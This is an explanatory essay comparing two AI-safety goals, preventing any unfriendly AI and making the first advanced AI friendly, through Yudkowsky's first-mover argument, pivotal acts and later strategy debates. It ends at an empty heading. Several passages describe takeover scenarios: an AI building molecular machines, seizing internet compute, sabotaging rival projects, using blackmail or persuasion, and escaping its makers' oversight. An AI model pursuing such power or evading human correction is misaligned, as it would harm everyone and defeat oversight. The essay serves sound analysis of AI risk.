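# Preventing any unfriendly AI or making the first advanced AI friendly: two goals for AI safety

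## What the two goals are and how they differ

AI safety is the field that tries to prevent or reduce harm from artificial intelligence. Part of it deals with the worst case, in which AI systems more capable than people kill everyone or permanently take control of the world. People who work on that danger can have either of two goals. The first is to prevent anyone from ever building an advanced AI that is dangerous in this way. The second is to make the first advanced AI a safe one, usually in the hope that it would deal with whatever AI came after it. The two goals sound alike, and people switch between them mid-argument, but they require different work. A worldwide ban would prevent dangerous AI without giving anyone a safe one, and a laboratory that learned to build a safe AI would not thereby stop its rivals from building dangerous ones.

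The term "AI safety" doesn't settle which goal the field has. *AI Safety vs. AI Security* (2025) treats safety as a property of an individual AI system, which is safe if it causes no unintended harm, even when its inputs or surroundings are uncertain. Under that definition, one can check each system separately without considering the world as a whole. Burden and colleagues (2023), in *From Turing’s Speculations to an Academic Discipline*, define "AI existential safety" as preventing AI technology from posing risks on the scale of human extinction, which covers the technology regardless of who builds it. Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025), in *What Is AI Safety?*, include any research that aims to prevent or reduce harm from AI systems. They regret that the field focuses mainly on future catastrophes, because this marginalizes work on bias, misinformation and privacy. Their broader definition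 leaves open what researchers who do work on catastrophe should try to achieve.

### The basic terms

Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, is an AI that can do roughly the full range of intellectual work that people can do. A superintelligence is an AI far better than the best people at nearly all of that work. The range of work an AI can do is separate from how well it does that work. Musser's *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent* gives the examples of pocket calculators, which are superhuman but narrow, and the first large language models, which were general but barely articulate.

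Companies define AGI differently. According to 吴 (2026), in *AGI 怎样才算真的来了？* (roughly, "When has AGI really arrived?"), OpenAI's 2018 charter defines it as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work. Google DeepMind grades systems on five levels by performance and generality. Anthropic prefers the term "powerful AI" and ties the idea to risk. "Superintelligence" is also used inconsistently. In September 2026 President Trump ordered US federal agencies to replace the term "AI" with "super intelligence", and Giella (2026), in *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies*, found that some agencies were still using "AI". Under the order, even a spam filter counts as super intelligence, though it doesn't in the usual sense, which is the one that matters for the two goals.

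The term "friendly AI" goes back to Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Singularity Institute, which later became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. In *Creating Friendly AI 1.0*, Yudkowsky (2001) used it for AI systems, whatever their inner workings, that make plans in the real world and whose actions benefit people and do not harm them. A friendly AI, then, is an advanced AI whose goals and behaviour are reliably good for humanity. An unfriendly AI is one that would do catastrophic harm if it had the power, even if it had no malice. In one of Yudkowsky's examples, somebody asks a machine to settle the Riemann hypothesis, a famous problem in mathematics, and the machine turns the whole solar system into computing hardware to do it, destroying humanity in the process.

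The words "if it had the power" matter because Yudkowsky ruled out any design whose safety depends on the AI having limited intelligence or false beliefs. He argued that such designs fail in the long run.

Most researchers today say "aligned" where Yudkowsky said "friendly". Tegmark (2017), in *Friendly AI*, links the two terms by arguing that the more capable machines become, the more it matters that their goals are aligned with ours, since intelligence is the ability to accomplish goals and a superintelligence would tend to get its way. But an AI is aligned if its goals match somebody's, and that person could be a dictator, so "friendly" is the better word here.

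### Every system, or one system

With these terms the two goals are short.

- The prevention goal: nobody ever builds an unfriendly AGI.
- The first-system goal: the first AGI that anyone builds is friendly.

The prevention goal applies to every AGI that any company, army or hobbyist ever builds, so a single unfriendly one defeats it. The first-system goal is met if the first advanced AI is friendly, even if a rival builds an unfriendly one a week later.

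A simple calculation shows how the two goals differ. Suppose each new AGI has a chance *p* of being unfriendly, independently of the others. The first-system goal then succeeds with probability 1 − *p*, and the prevention goal succeeds with probability (1 − *p*)ⁿ, where *n* is the number of AGIs ever built. If *p* is 5%, the first system has a 95% chance of being friendly, but the chance that no system is unfriendly is only about 36% for twenty systems and about 8% for fifty. Yudkowsky illustrated the point in 2001 with a deck of cards, in which anyone who keeps turning cards over eventually reaches the ace of spades.

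Neither goal entails the other. If the first AGI is friendly and a later one is unfriendly, the first-system goal is met but the prevention goal is not. The prevention goal can also be met without the first-system goal, but only if nobody builds an AGI or the first one is neither reliably beneficial nor bad enough to cause a catastrophe.

Getting from the first-system goal to the prevention goal requires a far more ambitious premise, pre-emption, and most of the dispute is about it. Pre-emption means that a friendly first system, or its makers using it, stops later unfriendly systems from being built or from doing harm. In the toy calculation, this amounts to denying that the draws are independent, because no more cards are drawn after the first good one.

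In the stronger form of the premise, the first system keeps anyone from building an unfriendly successor, which meets the prevention goal. In the weaker form, it only keeps such successors from doing harm. The prevention goal has then, strictly speaking, failed, because an unfriendly AGI exists, but most people who hold that goal would accept this outcome because they wanted to prevent a catastrophe.

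### Who builds the first system

The goal of making the first advanced AI friendly is often confused with a third aim, that the right people should build the first AGI. In 2011 Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, asked Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype who thought well of the Singularity Institute, whether the institute's research was useful. GiveWell published their phone call and the six weeks of emails that followed as Karnofsky and Tallinn (2011). On 15 May Tallinn wrote that friendliness research could help by raising the probability that a friendly AI comes first. On 17 May he wrote that the institute's work would raise the chances of "safety-aware developers" building the system under discussion, which is a claim about who builds the AI rather than whether it is friendly.

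Well-intentioned developers may still build an unfriendly AI if nobody knows how to build a friendly one. *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (2025) attributes to Yudkowsky the view that any superintelligence derived from current methods will be uncontrollable and will lead to human extinction. If he is right, replacing a careless laboratory with a careful one would not change the outcome. But if friendliness turns out to be easy to achieve, even a careless laboratory might build a friendly AI by luck.

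In the worlds between these extremes, care presumably improves the odds that the first advanced AI is friendly. The case for wanting careful developers in the lead depends on how much it improves them, which is a factual question. But a careful developer in the lead is at most a means to a friendly first system, and people who treat it as the goal itself haven't shown that it would produce one.

### Five hard cases

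If nobody ever builds an AGI, the prevention goal is met but the first-system goal is not. In *What is it to solve the alignment problem?*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith describes the corresponding outcome with superintelligence as having "avoided" the alignment problem rather than solved it, and he points out that humanity is avoiding it at present. He thinks giving up some of the benefits of superintelligence for the sake of safety should remain an option, and calls safety without those benefits a "costly non-failure". The prevention goal is only about avoiding a bad outcome, whereas a friendly first system would also be useful to people.

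If the first AGI is friendly and an unfriendly one follows two years later, the goal of making the first advanced AI friendly is met, but the goal of preventing any unfriendly AI is not. Whether humanity survives depends on what the friendly system and its makers did in those two years. Carlsmith allows for this kind of outcome. An actor can solve the alignment problem, in his sense, and still be too late, because a rogue AI is already loose, the actor holds too little of the world's power, or its safe methods are too slow for a race that is still going on. A friendly first system also might not try to prevent an unfriendly one. Yudkowsky thought a friendly AI would decide to acquire the power to settle such matters, but he conceded that the friendly decision might be never to acquire it.

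*The first AGI is unfriendly but too weak to do lasting harm.* Both goals have failed, but without disaster. Perhaps the machine is expensive to run and exists in only one copy, in a well-guarded building, and its makers catch it trying to get out. They might even benefit from learning early, and with little harm done, that their methods do not work. This case is the most direct counterexample to the view that the first system is the only chance. But people are safe only because the machine is weak, and its owners have strong commercial reasons to make it stronger. Unlike a friendly system, it would become dangerous if it got better hardware or a thousand copies of itself.

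Karnofsky spent much of the 2011 exchange on a kind of AGI that he compared to Google Maps. The user states a goal, and the program works out what the user means, predicts the outcome of each possible action from a fixed body of data, scores the outcomes against the goal and reports the best plan. It doesn't carry out the plan, just as Google Maps doesn't drive the car. Karnofsky thought the first AGI would very probably look like this. He also thought it would be enormously dangerous, because it would help its user get whatever the user wanted, and a greedy or malicious user would have no interest in research on friendliness. He thought it would be safe with a user who meant well and let other people check him.

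Tallinn agreed about the risk of misuse but doubted that the program would remain only an adviser. Anyone could connect it to a trivial "master" program that repeatedly queried it for data to send to the internet to bring about some measurable result, such as less oxygen in the atmosphere, and then sent the data. He saw a less than 10% chance that the first AGI would be such an adviser, free of side effects, and that nobody would use it to build another type of AGI. The two did not resolve their disagreement.

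Carlsmith would not call the obedient machine rogue. On his definition, an AI goes rogue only when it seeks power in ways that neither its user nor its designer intended, so an AI that a doomsday cult builds to destroy the world is working as intended when it sets about doing so. The Lifeboat Foundation, however, counts serving an organisation that most people would consider malevolent as one way an AGI could come to act malevolently. The definition of unfriendly AI above is closer to the foundation's view, since it depends on what the system would do with power. The obedient machine is therefore unfriendly if a tyrant controls it and in the middle ground if someone decent does, though a theft or an election could change who controls it. It is certainly not friendly, because nothing about the machine itself makes its behaviour *reliably* good for humanity. It would still be well suited to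 stopping its rivals, so a bad first system could pre-empt others just as easily as a good one. Karnofsky expected that the first reckless and unethical person to switch on such a machine would probably win.

*Several systems pass the threshold within weeks, and nobody can say which was first.* At least the confusion in this case is no longer hypothetical. OpenAI released its model GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026, and its president, Greg Brockman, welcomed the world to the AGI era. Jensen Huang, the chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, said that AGI had arrived. The AGI Society replied in *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) that neither man had specified a definition or a test, and that no generally accepted test exists. On ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark of unfamiliar puzzle worlds, Astra scored 62.7% in the standard set-up and 99.9% with software that preserved its reasoning between requests,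 so it isn't clear whether "the system" is the model or the model plus its software. Musser reports that, by some older definitions, AGI is several years old. 吴 cites the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, who expects that people will not find the turning point even in hindsight.

People who want the first advanced AI to be friendly must mean the first one strong enough to decide what becomes of its successors. Suppose they meant the first AGI, and AGI arrived some years ago as a chatbot. Then their goal has already succeeded or failed, and it made no difference, because no chatbot of that time could have stopped anyone from building another AI. If there is a point at which an AI becomes strong enough to decide what becomes of its successors, and the long-run outcome depends mainly on whichever AI reaches it first, there is a first-mover effect.

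Even with a clear threshold for advanced AI, the first-system goal begins to turn into the prevention goal if several systems cross the threshold close together. If five cross it in the same month and none can quickly shut out the others, all five have to be friendly. The lead that the first system needs depends on how fast a lead can be turned into control. Karnofsky guessed in 2011 that a week's head start would be plenty for an owner bent on taking over.

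### If friendliness comes in degrees

Several of the cases above involve systems that are neither friendly nor unfriendly, so the division may be too crude. Dario Amodei, who now runs Anthropic, raised this objection on the 2011 call between Karnofsky and Tallinn, after Tallinn compared working on AI risk to trying to defuse a bomb. Amodei found the framework of friendly and unfriendly AI so vague that he thought the leading possibility was that "these concepts just won't apply at all to what actually happens". He said there might be no bomb, or there might be one that looked very different from what anyone expected, and the actions people associate with defusing it might be the ones most likely to set it off.

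Tallinn answered that human intelligence had already transformed the planet, and that he could hardly imagine people creating minds as far above ours as ours are above an insect's without the world changing completely. He concluded that the burden of proof fell on those who thought the work could not be useful. His argument is a fair reason to think the stakes are high, but it does not show that advanced AIs come in two kinds, which Amodei had questioned.

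Carlsmith describes and rejects an argument that the two goals amount to the same thing. Its first premise is that a superintelligence with long-term goals will pursue them to the extreme, and nobody will be able to contain or correct it. Its second is that human values are fragile, meaning that a future shaped by *almost* the right goals, pushed to the extreme, contains almost nothing of worth. An AI with slightly wrong goals would therefore lead to the same outcome as one with very wrong goals, and only an AI with exactly the right goals would count as a success. Carlsmith takes neither premise for granted. People may be able to limit an AI's options, give it firm rules such as not lying, and keep the ability to correct it or shut it down. If they can, some AIs with imperfect goals will still be safe and useful in the conditions in which they actually work. The main question is whether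 people could still correct a superintelligence after switching it on.

The two goals differ just as much if Carlsmith is right that friendliness is a matter of degree. Suppose each system has a friendliness score, and for any given amount of power, a system that scores below some threshold causes a catastrophe. The prevention goal then concerns the lowest score among all the systems anyone ever builds, while the first-system goal concerns only the score of the first advanced system.

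The more powerful a system is, the better its values must be for it to count as friendly. A system that drafts letters can have rather bad values and do little damage. A system that prevents every other laboratory on Earth from building a rival has about as much power as anything could have, so its values need to be very good. A first AGI might therefore be friendly enough to be harmless in ordinary use but nowhere near friendly enough for anyone to trust it to block all rivals. Simply dividing systems into friendly and unfriendly overlooks this possibility, which makes it harder than it looked to prevent unfriendly AI by making the first AGI friendly.

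Scores don't address everything that worried Amodei. Carlsmith also describes a messy loss of control, in which many AIs with different aims go rogue separately, fight and trade with one another, and end up with all the power, though none of them planned it. In such a world, the character of the first system may matter little. He adds that people might hand over power to AIs that never go rogue, and that this too could turn out badly. In that case, even fully meeting the prevention goal might not have been enough.

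The first-system goal therefore depends on several questions. These are why anyone concluded in 2008 that the first AI had to be friendly, how much one safe system helps a world that may go on to build others, whether it would be far enough ahead to stop them, and whether anyone should use it for that. If the answers don't support the goal, the remaining questions are whether many friendly systems can hold off an unfriendly one, whether it helps to have careful developers in the lead, whether such a developer should stop on its own, and whether everyone could be made to stop or slow down together.

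## The 2008 argument that the first AI must be friendly

The first-system goal gained much of its early following from Eliezer Yudkowsky's chapter "Artificial Intelligence as a Positive and Negative Factor in Global Risk". Yudkowsky (2007) put a draft online, and Bostrom and Cirkovic (2008) published the finished version in *Global Catastrophic Risks*, a collection of essays on disasters from asteroids to plagues. Most of the chapter is about why advanced AI is dangerous, but near the end Yudkowsky addresses the two goals by asking how many people would have to cooperate for a plan to work.

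### Three kinds of strategy

Yudkowsky sorted plans for reducing the risk by who has to go along with them.

- A *unanimous* strategy needs everyone. A single defector or a small group can ruin it, with catastrophic results.
- A *majoritarian* strategy needs most members of some large group, such as a legislature, an electorate or the countries in the United Nations. It survives some refusals.
- A *local* strategy needs one group with enough talent, will and money to finish a specific task.

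Yudkowsky thought unanimous strategies, which need everyone to cooperate, were unworkable, though people keep proposing them. Majoritarian strategies, which need most people to cooperate, sometimes work, but he wrote that they take decades, several people's whole working lives and a good deal of luck, and that history books mostly record the movements that succeeded. He considered local strategies, which need only one capable group, ordinarily the most plausible. Raising a hundred million dollars is hard, he wrote, but vastly easier than pushing through a global political change.

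"Local" refers only to how many people have to act. A local strategy can still affect everyone, and this one must do so to work.

With these terms in place, Yudkowsky's argument runs as follows, though he didn't number the steps.

1. At some threshold of ability, an AI will probably make a sudden, large jump in intelligence.
2. The first AI past that threshold will then settle what happens to humanity. If it is unfriendly, it can kill everyone. If it is friendly, it can protect everyone from later AIs.
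3. Stopping all development instead would take unanimous cooperation, which nobody can get.
4. Therefore somebody has to build one friendly AI, on the first try, before anyone else builds an AI to a lower standard.

The three premises are empirical claims that could be false. The first fails if AI improves gradually. The second fails if no system ever gets far enough ahead to stop the others, or if a friendly system does but can't or won't stop them. The third fails if governments can detect and shut down the projects that matter.

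The argument also relies on a fourth bet, that one group can work out how to build a friendly AI in time. Yudkowsky called this a technical challenge of extreme difficulty but said he thought fallible people could meet it. His comparison between raising money and changing world politics leaves out the chance that the work the money funds will fail. If a worldwide halt and building a friendly AI on the first try are both nearly impossible, it doesn't help much that the second requires fewer people.

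### Why he expected a sharp jump

Yudkowsky used the first nuclear reactor to explain the jump. In December 1942 Enrico Fermi's team was stacking layers of uranium and graphite in Chicago. The pile's behaviour depended on *k*, the average number of neutrons from one fission that cause another fission. The reaction dies out if *k* is below 1 and grows if it is above 1. Fermi had calculated that *k* would reach 1 between the 56th and 57th layers. With the 57th in place and the control rods drawn out, *k* was 1.0006, and the neutron intensity doubled every two minutes. The physicists had added material steadily, but the pile's behaviour changed abruptly.

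He argued that the same could happen to an AI that improves its own ability to improve itself. Suppose each improvement leads on average to *k* more. If *k* is 0.9994, a single improvement leads to a total of 1/(1 − *k*), or about 1,700, and then the process stops. If *k* is 1.0006, the process needn't stop. Researchers could raise *k* from the lower figure to the higher one through ordinary, steady work without noticing.

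The reactor also illustrates how fast an AI could progress once it is running. Fermi could control it only because a small share of the neutrons came out about ten seconds late. Without that delay, the intensity would have doubled every tenth of a second at the same value of *k*. Yudkowsky concluded that we can learn little about the pace of a running AI from the slow pace of AI research, just as nobody could tell from the years of physics before 1942 how fast a chain reaction would go.

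This is a good argument that a sharp jump is possible, but a weak one that it is likely. Fermi could measure his *k* and predict the layer at which it would pass 1, whereas nobody had measured anything comparable for AI. *k* can also change. Yudkowsky, Salamon and colleagues (2010) acknowledged in *Reducing Long-Term Catastrophic Risks from Artificial Intelligence* that the easiest improvements may come first. In that case, *k* could start above 1 and then drop below it, and the process could peter out while the AI is still fairly weak. But they thought other factors pointed to a high rate of improvement, such as a glut of cheap hardware on which to run many fast copies of the first capable program.

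The 2008 chapter also gives reasons to expect a jump that don't depend on self-improvement. Natural selection enlarged our ancestors' brains gradually, yet their descendants eventually went from caves to skyscrapers very quickly by evolutionary standards. An AI project with a promising demonstration might attract enough money to buy a thousand times as much computing power. And people tend to put a village idiot and Einstein at opposite ends of the scale of intelligence, although the two are close together on the scale of possible minds, so an AI could look stupid until shortly before it overtook everyone. Yudkowsky doubted, however, that a thousand times the hardware would bring nearly a thousand times the intelligence, and he didn't find the exact story about Einstein plausible.

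He nonetheless considered sharp jumps more likely than not, though he declined to give narrow confidence intervals. He also thought caution was a reason to plan for them even if they were unlikely. A design that stays friendly through a huge jump can't rely on programmers being able to watch the AI, rewrite it, threaten it or withhold its rewards, since a much smarter AI could get around all of that. The AI has to be one that doesn't want to hurt anyone in the first place.

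### What the first AI past the threshold could do

The term "first-mover effect" comes from this chapter. Yudkowsky wrote that the effect requires the first AI to cross the threshold to be able to wipe out humanity if it is unfriendly, and to stop unfriendly AIs or secure humanity's future in some other way if it is friendly.

He gave much more detail about how an AI might become powerful than about how it would then protect anyone. A mind running a million times faster than a human brain would do a year of thinking in 31 seconds. He imagined one that learned to design proteins, had laboratories make them to order, and used them to build tiny machines that built better machines, until it could rearrange matter at the molecular scale. Getting from its first protein design to that point might take about a week. He offered this as one path he could think of, and assumed a smarter mind would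 find a better one.

The lead an AI needs could be quite different depending on the threshold. In one of his examples, an AI improves itself to superintelligence within weeks, and other projects are so few that none catches up in time. In another, two AIs are almost level, and the one that reaches molecular technology six hours earlier uses that time to disable its rival's research. In a third, an AI takes over the Internet's computing power, keeps it from everyone else, and then slows other projects through economic pressure, blackmail or persuasion.

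Bayesian Investor's *Global Catastrophic Risks* (2008), a blog review of the book, called some of the claims about speed implausible, but held that the argument requires only an important first-mover advantage, which depends only weakly on how fast AI improves. That is right about the third example, in which an AI wins by holding a resource that nobody else can get. Yudkowsky's favourite precedent was also slow. Humans ended up with all the technology, and chimpanzees with none, because our ancestors got there slightly earlier in evolutionary terms. But speed matters a great deal when rivals are close behind. An AI that needs ten years to turn its lead into control has to stay ahead for ten years, and how large leads have been is an empirical question.

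Yudkowsky considered three other scenarios, each combining an assumption about the damage an unfriendly AI could do with one about the protection a friendly AI could give.

| What an unfriendly AI could do | What friendly AIs could do | Strategy it calls for |
|---|---|---|
| The first AI can't cause a global catastrophe alone | A majority of friendly AIs can protect people from a few unfriendly ones | Majoritarian: make most AIs friendly |
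| The first AI can't cause a global catastrophe alone | One friendly AI, with human institutions, can fend off any number of unfriendly ones | Local and easy: build one friendly AI at some point |
| The first AI past the threshold can wipe out humanity | The first AI past the threshold can stop or contain hostile ones | Local and difficult: the first AI must be friendly |
| A single AI can destroy humanity despite the friendly ones | No AI can stop researchers from building one AI after another | Unanimous: nobody may ever build an unfriendly AI |

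The last row is the prevention goal with no help from a friendly first system. Yudkowsky wrote that humanity would be doomed in that case, and thought it fortunate that such a balance of abilities seemed unlikely. He gave no further reason for thinking it unlikely. This omission matters because if destroying is easier than protecting, one friendly system might leave people nearly as exposed as before. Elsewhere in the same chapter he worried about this imbalance in nanotechnology, noting that guns came centuries before bulletproof vests and that no shield can stop a nuclear explosion.

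He also argued that people don't get to choose the row, because whether a single defector can cause a global catastrophe with AI is no more up to us than the speed of light. This is only partly true, since what a mind can do to us depends on our defences as well as its design. For instance, the laboratories in his story could refuse suspicious orders. By his own account, the easy case in the second row would hold if human institutions could reliably tell friendly AIs from unfriendly ones and give the friendly ones power that people could take back. People might be able to build such institutions.

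### Why he ruled out stopping

The obvious alternative was relinquishment, meaning that everyone would leave the technology alone. Bill Joy, a co-founder of the computer company Sun Microsystems, had made the best-known case for it in "Why the Future Doesn't Need Us", an essay published in *Wired* magazine in April 2000. Yudkowsky agreed with Joy that the technology could be disastrous, but he wanted somebody to build it properly first rather than have the world restrict it, as Joy proposed.

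Yudkowsky argued that a local effort could speed up a good technology, that slowing down a dangerous one required the cooperation of a majority, which was difficult, and that halting one tended to require unanimity, which was impossible. He thought AI would be especially hard to halt, mainly because of hardware. Governments can limit nuclear weapons by controlling plutonium and enriched uranium, which take large and visible plants to produce. Computers are already in wristwatches and dishwashers, so he thought only a lack of knowledge was preventing dangerous AI. Better hardware also reduces the knowledge needed, because people can use brute force to build an AI they don't really understand, but brute force does nothing to make the AI friendly.

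Two years later, Yudkowsky and colleagues gave a different reason on behalf of the Singularity Institute. They cited Joy's proposal and replied that the benefits of well-designed AI, such as eradicating diseases and averting nuclear war, could be as large as the dangers. They argued that these benefits, and the advantage AI would give to whoever had it, would make a restrictive global treaty hard to enforce. The Institute had therefore mainly promoted AI whose good motives stay stable while it improves itself.

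Stability matters because the plan is to get an AI right only once. A friendly AI that rewrites itself might make a million changes to its code, and one bad change could make it unfriendly. The 2010 paper answers this worry with an example about Gandhi. If somebody offered him a pill that would make him want to kill people, he would refuse it because he doesn't want people to die. In the same way, an AI that cares about people should avoid changes that would stop it from caring, if it can predict their effects.

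One objection to a halt is that computers are everywhere and only knowledge is missing, in which case a halt would fail even if every government wanted it. The other is that AI is too useful to give up. In that case a halt would fail because governments don't want it enough, though a bad enough scare could change their minds. "Difficult to enforce" is also weaker than "impossible", and the 2010 paper lists international cooperation, and ways to avoid an arms race that the least careful competitor might win, among the subjects worth researching.

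A halt also doesn't need everyone's consent, just as laws against murder don't need the consent of murderers. It requires that everyone able to build the dangerous system either chooses not to or gets caught, and how hard that is depends on how many such people there are and how visible their work is. Yudkowsky could imagine regulators effectively controlling a small set of extremely expensive computers. He didn't think this would hold AI back forever, since "yesterday's supercomputer is tomorrow's laptop", or that friendly AI would need such machines. But if the first AGI does need them, a halt would only have to bind their owners until the hardware becomes cheap. The Institute's successor later turned towards policy and outreach in its *MIRI 2024 Mission and Strategy Update* and eventually supported a halt.

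### Dealing cards until an ace appears

In 2008 Yudkowsky revised the card-deck analogy he had used in 2001. In the new version, the aces stand for superintelligences, and the dealer keeps drawing cards until an ace turns up. The ace of hearts is a friendly superintelligence and the ace of clubs is an unfriendly one.

He used the image to argue against building AIs that choose never to grow beyond some safe level of ability. Unless such capped AIs can defeat uncapped ones or prevent people from building them, they "cancel out of the equation", and the dealing continues.

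Suppose each new AI has a chance *r* of being a friendly superintelligence and a chance *b* of being an unfriendly one, and is otherwise capped at a level below superintelligence. If the process ends with the first superintelligence, the chance that it is friendly is *r*/(*r* + *b*). If *r* is 1% and *b* is 9%, that chance is 10%. If people build so many capped AIs that *r* falls to 0.1% and *b* to 0.9%, more AIs will probably be built before the first superintelligence, but the chance that it is friendly is still 10%.

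A later version appears on the page about pivotal acts at the online forum LessWrong. A pivotal act is a single action that ends or drastically reduces the danger from unfriendly AI. In this version, a red ace is a good superintelligence, a black ace is a bad one, and the deck may also contain a Joker that permanently stops anyone from drawing an ace. If the Joker has a chance *j* of turning up at each draw, the chance of ending with a black ace falls from *b*/(*r* + *b*) to *b*/(*r* + *b* + *j*). The Joker also rules out the red aces, so drawing it isn't necessarily good.

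The later version also has cards that change the deck. A card that raises the share of red aces from 10% to 90% counts as pivotal, even though the dealing goes on. One that raises it from 50% to 51% is highly desirable but not pivotal, and one that makes the dealing 1% slower makes no real difference. As an example, the page describes an AI that can't safely be allowed to act freely but can build a device to scan human brains and run them at high speed. Its makers use it to run fifty researchers at 10,000 times normal speed, who do 10,000 years of work on the alignment problem in one calendar year.

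This addition weakens the case against capped AIs. In the 2008 argument, they mattered only if they could beat or block an uncapped AI. But a capped AI that helps researchers learn how to make superintelligence friendly changes *r* and *b*, so its effect no longer cancels out.

The same goes for delay. If the mix of cards in the deck is fixed, dealing more slowly only postpones the result. But if people use the time to replace black aces with red ones, a slower deal improves the odds. A delay of 1% would hardly matter, but a delay of twenty years might. The 2008 image fixes the deck in advance, so it leaves out the main reason for wanting a slowdown.

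### If the sharp jump never comes

Yudkowsky argued that if AI turned out to improve gradually, it should be possible to switch to making a majority of AIs friendly, and the work done to prepare for a first mover would still be useful. He compared this to driving a car over a bridge built for trucks. An AI designed to stay friendly in extreme conditions should also stay friendly in milder ones, but the reverse may not hold. He therefore worried more about people planning for slow growth and meeting a sharp jump than about the opposite mistake.

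This seems sound as engineering, but politically it is hard to reconcile with his view that majoritarian strategies need decades of work and a movement built from nothing. If people put everything into making the first system friendly and learn only later that no jump is coming, they won't have spent those decades building the movement. They may have an excellent design but no way to get most of the world's developers to use it.

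### Whose system it had to be

"Somebody has to build a friendly AI first" could be read to mean "the Institute has to". On 27 October 2013, the Institute, by then renamed the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), discussed its strategy with three outsiders: Jacob Steinhardt, then a graduate student in computer science at Stanford, and Karnofsky and Amodei, who had both been on the 2011 call (MIRI, 2014).

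In Open Philanthropy's transcript *A conversation about MIRI strategy*, Yudkowsky began by saying that civilisation wasn't dealing with the friendliness of AI, so the mission was to "just go do it". But he added that the friendly system did not have to come from MIRI and could come from any project that showed enough concern for safety.

By "enough" he meant far more concern than he saw in any AI project of the time, starting at the beginning of the design. He had never had much hope of giving a random project that was about to destroy the world results that would make its AI safe. He thought developers could fit many kinds of component into a friendly design, but probably couldn't add friendliness to a powerful jumble of components afterward. If so, the 2008 fallback is harder than it looked, because most developers would have to adopt the right design from the beginning.

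Steinhardt disagreed that safety had to come first. He thought that the more technical research people do, the later in a system's development they can add safety. Building it in from the start takes the least technical work, he said, but much more outreach. So in his view, MIRI would still have to persuade other people, even if it called its strategy technical, unless it meant to build the AI itself.

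Karnofsky and Yudkowsky's disagreement over strategy was again largely about whether there would be a sharp jump. Karnofsky expected that better AI would give researchers many chances to test and learn before anyone had to get a superintelligence right. Yudkowsky said he would be much more optimistic if he expected a series of gradually larger AI disasters that people could chart and learn from. He didn't expect one, because he thought a self-improving AI would cause new kinds of problems.

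Yudkowsky's plan to be first also excluded designs that would take too long to develop, even if they were safe. In the conversation, Amodei and Karnofsky were interested in AIs that only answer questions or suggest plans. Yudkowsky replied that a powerful system with no goals of its own might be possible, but would take fifty years longer to develop than a friendly AI, and by then somebody else would have built something dangerous. Luke Muehlhauser, MIRI's executive director, remarked that many other approaches would be available "if we get to convince the whole world to stop building AI". The slower designs therefore become options again if the world can stop or slow down AI development.

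## Why one safe system does not by itself make the world safe

Yudkowsky's 2008 plan needed only one friendly AI because that AI would stop or contain the others. If it does neither, its makers have made one system safe while other developers keep building systems that may be dangerous.

### Local and global solutions

In *Global Solutions vs. Local Solutions for the AI Safety Problem*, Turchin, Denkenberger and Green (2019) called a solution local if it affects only one AI, and global if it ensures that no AI on Earth is dangerous. Aligning an AI with human values or "boxing" it (cutting it off from the outside world) is local, while a worldwide ban on AI is global. Yudkowsky's "local" strategies, which need only one group to act, can still aim at a global solution in this sense.

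Turchin and colleagues put global solutions into four groups, mainly according to how many advanced AIs there end up being.

- *No AI.* A ban, a war or a shortage of some necessary input prevents anyone from building AGI. They counted about 200 chip factories in the world and thought that closing them might slow AI drastically, though enough computers might already exist.
- *One AI.* The first superintelligence prevents people from creating any others.
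- *Many AIs.* A large number of AIs keep watch on one another and stop any that goes rogue.
- *Humans inside AI.* People become part of the AI, for instance through brain implants or as copies of human minds running on computers.

The last group probably can't work alone. Turchin and colleagues cite the philosopher Nick Bostrom's worry that a stronger AI with no need for its human parts could appear inside such a system. They conclude that the system would need an AI police force too.

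"Global Solutions vs. Local Solutions for the AI Safety Problem" mainly argues that a local solution, which makes one AI safe, can't determine the course of history by itself, since other AIs with different properties may appear. A local solution becomes global only if something outside the AI's design spreads it, which the paper calls an "external transfer mechanism". An international agreement could do this, as could the first AI if it became a singleton, a world order with one decision-maker at the top.

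Turchin and colleagues also describe a commercial way to spread a safety method. A method that can give any AI whatever goals its maker chooses would appeal to selfish developers as well as kind ones, because nobody wants to lose control of their own AI. A company could sell the method with training and customer support, much as companies sell antivirus software. Or it could sell safe, ready-made AI so cheaply that few others would have a reason to build their own. But Turchin and colleagues concede that a buyer could use the method to give an AI a dangerous, egoistic goal, so some AIs could still be unfriendly even if every laboratory in the world had the method.

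The other mechanisms also carry risks. If the first AI is in the United States and has to stop one in China, its action could count as an act of war, and a rival that learned of the plan might strike first. Turchin and colleagues therefore recommend choosing a local solution partly by how safely it could spread, a criterion on which a perfectly boxed AI does badly even though it is safe itself.

### Four ways to end the period of risk

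Dewey (2015) wrote in *Long-term strategies for ending existential risk from fast takeoff* that if every AI project carries some risk of a fast-takeoff catastrophe, our chances of survival "decay exponentially" until the period of risk is over. A fast takeoff is a transition from roughly human-level AI to superintelligence in days or months. Dewey found four classes of strategy that could plausibly end this period: international coordination, a sovereign AI that acts independently across the world, a project whose members use powerful AI to get the upper hand, and a decisive advantage from some other technology.

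Dewey's list is based on who gets the power to end the danger, while the four groups above are based on how many AIs remain afterwards. The two fit together roughly as follows.

| What ends the period of risk | Advanced AIs that could remain |
|---|---|
| International coordination | None under a ban, one if governments build it together, many if they only set rules |
| A sovereign AI | One, which answers to nobody |
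| A project empowered by AI | One, under its makers' control |
| Another decisive technological advantage | None, or whatever its holder allows |

The "one AI" group therefore covers two different situations. A sovereign AI needs good values, because nobody can overrule it. If people stay in charge, their values and their ability to keep control matter too. Governments could also build the one AI jointly. Turchin and colleagues discuss the AI researcher Ben Goertzel's proposal for an "AI Nanny", somewhat smarter than people and equipped with surveillance systems and robots, that would keep the planet under control while people worked out how to build something better. Critics replied that making the nanny safe would mean solving almost all of the problems it was supposed to give people time to solve.

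Dewey's list has no clear counterpart to having AIs police one another. One reason may be that a balance between AIs doesn't end the period of risk, since it has to hold again each time somebody builds a new AI.

Dewey also thought a good strategy has to work even if governments get involved, for example if a state takes over the leading project. It has to account for the extra work of controlling a powerful AI on top of building one, and for projects that can't or won't do that work. A purely local solution doesn't meet this last condition, because it does nothing about developers who don't use it.

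### What repeated risk does to the odds

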